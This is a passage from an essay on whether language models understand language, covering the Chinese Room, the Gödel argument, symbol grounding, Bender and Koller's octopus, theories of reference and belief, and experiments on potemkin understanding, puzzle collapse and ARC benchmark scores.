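Training makes the premise harder to defend in one respect. Searle's bored man could read his symbols as chess moves because he saw nothing that tied them to anything else. The numbers in a trained network are related to one another in many ways, and if the network has a camera, some of them change when an apple comes into view. A chess reading would have to fit all of this, including what the network would have done with other inputs. Block and Chalmers made a similar point in response to Searle's claim that anything, even the paint on a wall, could count as running a program. Researchers can also look for numbers like these in a real network and alter them, so experiments can partly test what the numbers track.

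Wright's answer to whether a state that tracks apples in the right way amounts to understanding them depends on his definition of understanding. He defines it as processing information with structures functionally comparable to those that matter for understanding in human brains. On that definition, he has a good case that models have some elements of understanding. But Searle's argument was directed at definitions of that kind, so Wright can't dismiss it by adopting one.

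Wright thinks that tying understanding to experience would make Searle's position impossible to argue with. He also says that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, though Searle writes there of producing "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it" from other chemistry. Still, its argument does not rest on consciousness. Searle later described it as showing that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality, the property of being about something. In 2013 Terry Horgan went further, arguing that the real lesson of the Chinese room is that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an evolutionary difficulty for this view. Creatures that behaved exactly as we do without feeling anything would have fared just as well with predators and mates, so natural selection could not have favoured those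 who really understood.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi think the mistake is to confuse meaning with someone's experience of it. They argue that once the mathematician Évariste Galois had defined a group, the definition had consequences that held whether or not anyone was aware of them. This is a good reason to think structures of meaning can exist without being felt, but it doesn't show that a system that tracks such a structure understands it, unless one already accepts an ability account of understanding or something close to it.

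Another argument that programs can't understand appeals to norms. Calling a rattlesnake a tiger is a mistake, and one might hold that a speaker means something only if she takes responsibility for getting it right. John Haugeland argued that genuine meaning presupposes a capacity for commitment in how one lives. A doctor who diagnoses preeclampsia has to answer for the diagnosis, while a model that gives the same diagnosis has nothing at stake. This difference is real, but it concerns the model's situation and doesn't rule out that something running a program could be in the doctor's situation.

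### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A different argument against thinking machines starts from mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

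The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine is equivalent to a human mind. The statements that the machine can prove form a system like F, so a person can construct its G and see that G is true, though the machine cannot prove it. The person can do the same for any other machine proposed. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any procedure they could know to be sound. He thought that explaining their insight would require new physics.

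The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the person has proved less than she thinks. What Gödel's reasoning gives her is a conditional:

if F is consistent, then G is true

F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, she needs to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it doesn't follow that she can. A program that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way to check it for contradictions. Experts have missed contradictions in far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they contradicted each other.

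Penrose answers that mathematicians know their established methods are sound. Even if they do, they would still have to recognise that a particular program, perhaps billions of steps long, captures exactly those methods before they could assert its G. Penrose thinks it implausible that mathematicians reason by a procedure they could not recognise as their own. But the theorem doesn't rule this out, and if the brain works by a procedure, nobody has written it down.

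Turing had responded to the objection in 1950, before Lucas put it forward. He accepted that every machine of the relevant kind has questions it cannot answer correctly, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine gives one. A person who outwits one machine has also not outwitted all of them at once, and another machine might be cleverer.

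His remark about wrong answers applies well to language models. The arithmetic inside a network follows exact rules, but the mathematical claims in its output are not theorems of a consistent system. Some are false, and some contradict others, so Gödel's theorem places no limit on which sentences the model can assert. When asked about the system F, the model can get as far as the person did, by writing out Gödel's reasoning and concluding that G is true if F is consistent.

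## Whether text alone can give words meaning

The psychologist Stevan Harnad drew a narrower lesson from the Chinese Room than Searle did. He concluded that symbols need a connection to things as well as to one another, and he thought a machine could have that connection. It is hard to say whether language models have it, because they are pretrained only on text.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

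Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese characters, so looking one up only leads to others. This would be very difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he says a purely symbolic model of the mind is in that position. Its symbols, like the words in a book, mean something only to the people who interpret them.

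Not every word needs its own link to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress stops once a reader has learned enough of the defining words in some other way, and asks how large that starting vocabulary must be. The doctor from the earlier example probably learned much of what she knows about preeclampsia from textbooks. She may never have been pregnant, but she has had headaches and taken people's blood pressure, and the textbooks could build on that experience.

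Harnad proposed to ground the elementary words in perception. A system would first form copies of what its senses receive, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever the detector picks out. It could build further concepts from descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the detectors. As Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he posed the problem only for symbolic AI and was hopeful that it could be solved. Language models don't fit neatly into either of his categories, since they are neural networks that initially learn only from symbols.

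### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

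The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

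Their claim depends on two definitions. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them for:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which concern something outside language, such as getting a window opened. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i, and understanding e means recovering i from it. A second relation, C, links expressions to their conventional meanings, which stay the same from one occasion to the next. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form can learn neither M nor C, however much form it receives, because its data contain only the expressions.

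This is narrower than the claim that machines can't understand language. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and accept that such a system can learn grammar and which words have similar meanings. They also allow that text paired with photographs could teach some meaning. The pairing is essential because a model trained on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs would have no way to tell how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

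Much of the argument's force comes from defining meaning as a relation between text and something outside it, since text alone then contains only one side of the relation. A learner might still be able to infer the other side, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Bender and Koller's own programming example shows how. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and argue that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to execute it. But public code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. They concede that these tests supply some grounding, but say a developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret them. That seems unnecessary, because a network will predict the expected value in a test more accurately if it has worked out what the code does, whether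 or not anybody has told it what a test is. Coconuts are a harder case, because text can contain facts about coconuts but not the coconuts themselves.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually be found out, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning has to store its answers, as Blockhead does, but language models don't store theirs. The octopus has also heard only two islanders' conversations, whereas a model's training text mentions bears, sticks and weapons many times. A chatbot in 2026 would very likely have something sensible to suggest to A. However, such a chatbot has had further training on human ratings, so it isn't the kind of system the argument is about. Good advice about bears also wouldn't show that a text-only system could pick out a coconut from a row of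 objects, the other thing the octopus can't do.

Some translation programs learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to connect them. Bender and Koller admit that if these programs became as accurate as conventionally trained ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. They may be right, but anyone who explains every success this way is no longer testing their conclusion by how programs behave.

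They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about learning from form alone, because television pairs words with pictures and the children still didn't learn.

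### What "stochastic parrots" meant

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They say that its text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and cite the octopus paper for the theoretical argument. They also argue that readers are taken in because people make sense of language by guessing at the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when no person produced it.

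A model that fits the phrase can stitch pieces together into new sentences as well as repeat memorised passages. The paper did not rule out machine understanding by other means. Most of it concerns social harm, including text that enters a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A fluent mistranslation can do that damage whether or not machines understand language. The denial that models have any model of the world, however, is a factual claim about the inside of trained networks. It was inferred from their training data, and researchers have since tested it on networks that play board games.

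### Borrowing reference from other people

Millière and Buckner survey several philosophical replies to the sceptics. Mandelkern and Linzen start from the theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On that theory, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to an occasion when someone named it. A speaker at the end of the chain may know little about the thing, or be wrong about it. A patient who has only overheard the word "preeclampsia" can ask whether she has it, and her question is about the same disorder the doctor treats. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in this way too, provided the model counts as part of the linguistic community that uses them.

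The main difficulty is that Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the previous speaker, and a model may have no intentions. Koch answers that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because engineers built the model to continue the patterns of past use. Pepp drops the requirement and points out that people can pass on a name by repeating it mechanically or involuntarily. Her answer seems better, since Koch has to explain why a design should count as a substitute for a speaker's intention.

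Even if the reply succeeds, it shows that a model's words can refer to things without showing that the model understands them. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, yet the octopus still can't build the catapult. The patient can refer to preeclampsia without understanding it. The doctor can call a model's diagnosis mistaken only if the model's sentences can be true or false, and this theory allows that. But it gives her no reason to think the model understands the disease.

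Lederman and Mahowald accept something close to this. Their view, which they call bibliotechnism, is that language models are a cultural technology, like a library. A library's books contain meaningful sentences although the library means nothing by them, and a model's text likewise gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training data. Harnad had used books to show that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own, but Lederman and Mahowald use the comparison to argue that a model's text is meaningful even if its meaning is derived from human writing.

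New names are a problem for this view. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and names one of its towers "Gullhold". Nobody has used that name before, so the model can't have inherited what it refers to. Lederman and Mahowald allow that the model might intend to name the tower, if attributing that intention to it best explains its behaviour. That is a large concession for a view that compares models to libraries, since a library doesn't intend anything. Pepp suggests a smaller concession, that the model might have a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, which doesn't require full beliefs or intentions.

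### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill question how much reference matters to meaning. "Justice" has no clear object to point to and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both are meaningful. On their view, such terms get their meaning from their role among other concepts, that is, from what follows from them and what they rule out. Text contains a lot of evidence about those roles, so a model could learn them without contact with the things themselves.

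The standard objection is holism. If a word's meaning depends on its connections to every other word, then changing any connection changes the meaning of every word. A doctor who learned a new fact about blood pressure would then mean something slightly different by "preeclampsia", and no two speakers would mean quite the same thing by it. This problem is serious, but it affects people as much as models, so it gives no special reason to deny meaning to machines. Another objection applies to models in particular, because Ned Block's original version of the theory included links to perception and action as well as links between concepts. Part of the role of "horse" is that people say it when they see one, and a model trained only on text lacks that part.

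The two examples also offer Piantadosi and Hill less support than they might hope for. No perpetual motion machine exists, but people understand the phrase partly because they have seen things move and stop. The phrase gets its meaning indirectly, from words that are connected to the world.

In an example from the linguist Christopher Manning, someone who has never seen a shehnai learns part of what the word means by hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that meaning consists of networks of connections between linguistic forms, and that language models therefore learn meanings. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, objects that the explanation helps only a person who already understands some of its words. He distinguishes context, which includes the situations people live in, from "co-text", the surrounding words. He says models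 have only co-text, but that it makes up for the missing context remarkably well because it comes from people who had the context.

Durt is right that Manning's listener is not in the model's position. But to show that co-text alone could never be enough, Durt imagines a person who knows only numerical relations between tokens, and compares that person to the man in the Chinese Room. His argument is therefore open to the same reply as Searle's, that the system might understand even if the person does not.

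### What human feedback might add

Mollo and Millière look for meaning in the model's internal states rather than in its words. They rely on a theory that explains how a state can be wrong about something. A frog, for example, snaps at flies and occasionally at bees. If natural selection favoured the state that triggers the snap because it helped frogs catch flies, then the state's function is to help catch flies, and snapping at a bee is an error. If the state were instead about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken.

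A network's training can select its states in a similar way, but predicting the next token seems to give them only the function of tracking words. According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences gives some states the function of tracking the world, because people reward factually accurate answers and training then favours states that help produce them. On this argument, a model could represent things outside language without a camera or a body, and having either would not be enough for it to do so.

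The argument's weak point is that raters may reward something other than accuracy. They can only prefer answers that seem accurate to them, and they may also prefer confident or agreeable ones. Training may then have selected some states because they track what raters like, and on this theory that is what those states represent. The difference between what raters like and what is accurate probably varies by subject, since a rater can easily check the capital of France but few could check a differential diagnosis. The argument therefore works best for models whose developers score answers against known results.

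### Beliefs and intentions

Several of these disputes depend on whether models have intentions. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of intentions, Kripke's theory requires them, and Lederman and Mahowald's account requires them for new names. Interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain its behaviour, is one way to justify attributing intentions to models. If the output of the doctor's model includes a suggestion of preeclampsia, a request for a urine protein test and a warning against delay, the simplest explanation may be that the model believes the patient has the disorder.

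Cappelen and Dever defend a strong version of this. They argue that we speak literally when we say chatbots answer questions, and that answering requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to respond. On their view, anyone who grants that a chatbot answers questions has the same reason to grant that it has those beliefs and intentions. The claim that we speak literally is doubtful, because people also say that a satnav thinks the car is in a field, and hardly anyone infers that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to take the ordinary description literally for the chatbot but not for the satnav. The obvious reason is that the chatbot's behaviour is far more flexible and coherent, but then the evidence for its beliefs is that behaviour, and the way we talk about it adds little.

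Some sceptics regard all such talk as a category mistake. Others accept it as a useful fiction, without claiming anything about what the model is really like. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject several of the usual sceptical arguments but stop short of Cappelen and Dever's conclusion. They find that nearly all existing theories of belief and desire require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong but the evidence for stable dispositions is inconclusive, although the way models behave in games suggests something like planning.

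Stability is a difficulty. If the doctor's model favours preeclampsia when she lists the symptoms in one order and gallstones when she lists them in another, there is little reason to treat either diagnosis as its belief. Goldstein and Levinstein also separate the two questions, asking about representations in the underlying language model and about dispositions in the chatbot built on it. The separation is useful because a developer can change how a chatbot behaves by changing its instructions, without changing the network's weights.

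Looking for beliefs inside the network has not settled the question either. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, show up by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model says. When they tested popular methods for reading truth from a model's internal numbers, the methods did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had learned from. The methods were probably detecting something that only accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. This is evidence against the methods, but it doesn't show whether the models had beliefs that better methods would find.

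Measuring a model's confidence is no easier. Keeling and Street point out that its consistency over repeated trials depends partly on settings the user controls. The probabilities it assigns are also probabilities of tokens, but a doctor wants to know how probable the disease is. She could phrase the same diagnosis in dozens of ways, and the model would assign each wording a different probability.

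### Pictures, tools and what evidence could settle

Bender and Koller's argument does not cover many of the systems now in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for models that process images, code and tool commands as well as language. A model trained on captioned pictures meets part of Harnad's requirement, because it can form states that respond to pictures of horses and connect them to the word "horse". Durt objects that even a video reaches the model as text. But light reaches the brain as nerve signals, so encoding alone can't disqualify the model. On Mollo and Millière's account, whether the model's states represent horses still depends on what training selected them to do.

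Tools, unlike pictures, let a model find out what a program does by running it. The model in the Java example had no such access. The program's output is text, but it depends on the program rather than on anyone's writing habits. If developers also train the model on the results of its actions, training will favour states that help it succeed, which partly answers the worry about what human raters like. But success depends on the task, and an agent that works with files and databases has access to the patient's pain only through the words someone typed about it.

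Experiments could settle the octopus story's prediction about behaviour. A fair test would use a model trained only to predict text, with no human ratings or images, and ask it for help with a device not described in its training data. Experiments that alter a model's internal states can also help show what those states track.

Mollo and Millière's theory can be only partly tested this way. Researchers could compare a model before and after human feedback to see which states the training strengthened. But on their theory, what a state represents depends on its history, so two networks with identical weights could represent different things if one got its weights through training and the other by accident. Researchers could not find this difference by inspecting the weights, but they could find it in records of the training.

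Experiments on a model can't settle whether reference requires an intention, or whether a concept's role is enough for meaning. These questions are about what reference and meaning are, so they would remain open even if researchers knew everything about how the model worked. Whether a model has beliefs is partly an empirical question. Researchers can measure how often its diagnosis stays the same when the prompt is reworded, but they also need a theory of how much stability belief requires. It can't require perfect stability if people count as having beliefs.

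## Experiments that separate understanding from correct answers

Asking more questions of the same kind won't help the doctor find out whether her model is tracking the disease or using a shortcut, because the shortcut will probably work on those too. Experimenters therefore look for questions on which the two methods would give different answers. They can change something that shouldn't matter, like the patient's name, or test the same concept in another way, for instance by asking a model that has defined a term to pick out examples of it.

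A simple example is the letter-string analogy, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such puzzles as accurately as people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later studies, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse when the puzzles were varied in ways that made no difference to people. Without the human results, the new versions might simply have been harder.

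A new edition of an exam can also separate understanding from correct answers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants scored higher. One possible explanation is that the older problems were in the models' training data.

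### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether this also holds for models. They let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f marks each piece as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of items S that no person gets entirely right without understanding the concept:

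if f is an interpretation a person might hold, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it gets every item in the test set S right but its interpretation still differs from the correct interpretation f*. Training does not guarantee that a model's misunderstandings will resemble people's, so an exam that is valid for people may not be valid for models.

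The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to classify examples of each concept, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, then correctly judged that they don't. Its last answer shows that it had enough information about sound to spot the failure, so the fact that it receives words as tokens and never hears them is a weak excuse. A better excuse is that GPT-4o gave its first attempt, whereas people usually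 check a rhyme before they show anyone the poem.

Among concepts that the models had defined correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The scoring makes the first figure look worse than it is. A coin would get half the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make pure guessing score 1:

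2 × (share of wrong answers) = 0.55

The models therefore got about 28 per cent of the classification questions wrong. The doubling is defensible, but readers can easily take 0.55 to mean that the models failed more than half the time.

The lack of a human comparison group is a bigger problem. Mancoridis and colleagues print examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail the whole test. Some questions are hard, such as one that asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Plenty of economics students who understand the idea would get this wrong. In the psychology questions, models had to say whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and three psychologists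 decided the correct answer by majority. DeepSeek-R1 had a failure score of 0.82 on those questions but 0.18 on classifying game-theory examples, which have definite answers. Some of its "failures" on the Reddit posts may have been reasonable disagreements.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models grade their own answers. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a related question, in which someone at a family reunion says "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and answered that the two people are third cousins. When the researchers showed it this answer again, it marked the answer wrong, although it was right. Each brother is a great-grandfather of one of the two people, so the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both. That is one generation further back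 than the ancestors second cousins share, which makes the two people third cousins.

The researchers count this as a failure of understanding, since a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. Across nine models, the rate of such disagreements was 31 per cent, which they doubled to give a score of 0.62. They call this a lower bound because it misses cases where the model approves a bad answer. It may be a lower bound on errors, but losing count of the generations is different from misunderstanding what a cousin is, and people lose count too. In another test, they asked models whether examples the models had written themselves fitted the concept. o3-mini scored 0.03 on that test, close to perfect, but 0.66 on the self-grading test, so it is hard to see both scores as measures of the same incoherence.

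The study shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that a model of 2024 or early 2025 could use the concept. The exact rates apply only to that generation of models, and newer ones would need a new test. I don't think the study shows that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human would, because that claim requires results from humans.

### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made its solution longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Anyone who understands the procedure should be able to apply it to a taller stack, given enough time and care.

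The researchers tried this puzzle and three others on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of steps before answering. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm made no difference.

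Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.) Lawsen is plainly right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds k people, where k is at most three, can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across, so models were scoring zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

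Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows roughly 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. However, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But shortening an answer doesn't explain Apple's finding that, with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move about 40 moves in.

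Lawsen's most interesting objection is that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if he asked for a short program that prints the moves. Their accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply, fairly, that such programs are probably in the training data. They also cite Searle's Chinese Room to argue that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. This argument is less convincing, because a program that works for any number of disks is usually better evidence of understanding the procedure than a list of moves for one stack.

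If the models had the procedure, why did they go wrong when they carried it out? Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all m moves right is then

pᵐ

With p = 0.99, that is 73 per cent for five disks, 8 per cent for eight, and about 0.003 per cent for ten. A small, constant error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the decline on the Tower of Hanoi fits a build-up of small random errors, even after the researchers shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorised solutions. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to poor execution rather than poor planning.

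Random slips don't explain all the failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position before choosing the next. This should have helped if the model was only losing track, but its performance collapsed just as early. As the puzzles grew, its choices moved further from both random play and the best play, which looks more like a consistent bias than random slips. In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the model failed on unfamiliar inputs, as the more careful sceptics predict.

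Newer models have passed these particular collapse points. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, among others, on nine kinds of puzzle. Both solved harder versions, and went furthest on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, but eventually failed. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models solved 1 per cent of its deepest problems unaided, and 44 out of 50 when they could run code. Other researchers have removed the collapse with additional machinery. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The whole system achieved this, rather than one model answering alone.

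So models from early 2026 and before were still unreliable at long, exact procedures without help, as most people are. Shojaee and colleagues report no human results, but I expect few people could dictate 255 correct moves without a pencil, even among those who can explain the procedure.

### The rule behind the answer

A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute uses a simpler set called ConceptARC, built around ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) reported a large gap between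 people and the best models. Two years later, o3 got 77 per cent of the grids right, against 73 per cent for people.

Beger and colleagues, from the same group, asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and compared their rules with those given by human participants. In one task the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another task the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occur least often, which happened to give the right answer.

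About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The human figure is the least certain, because the researchers could not classify roughly 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

The comparison may not be fair, because people saw pictures while the models received each grid as a table of numbers. Nobody looking at a picture would think of sorting red and blue by their code numbers, but someone given a table of digits might. Beger and colleagues agree that nobody has tested this. They reply that other people had used high scores on the number version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that those claims don't follow from the scores. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the difference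 comes from the solver and how much from the format.

A defender of the models could add that a few examples never determine a single rule, so a rule that fits them all isn't a mistake. Beger and colleagues don't call it a mistake either. The model solved a different task from the one the designers had in mind, and the difference starts to matter when someone gives the model a new grid on which its rule and the intended rule give different answers.

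Also, a stated rule may not describe how the model reached its answer, though the grid did follow from the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the team examined. However, when the researchers ran the same tasks three times, the rule fell into the same category each time in only about 55 per cent of cases, so the results describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

When the models received pictures instead, their grid scores understated their grasp of the rules rather than overstating it. Even with the ability to run code, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of tasks. Gemini got 5.8 per cent of the grids and 23.5 per cent of the rules right. The models often found the rule but then failed to read or draw the grid properly.

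All three of these models are from 2025, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues made 1,600 new tasks on the same concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best freely downloadable model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks. If a model had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1 per cent of tasks. A result near 24 per cent would therefore mean that the model had a dependable rule for some tasks and a less reliable method for many others. Mondorf and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so we can't tell from their results whether those have the same problem.

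### What the newest scores change

Sceptics could rely on the ARC puzzles only for a short time. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored about 54 per cent, and an early version of o3 then reached 88 per cent on a different set of hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues made a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent under tight limits on computing, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

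In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long history instead of losing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

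| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still enormous.

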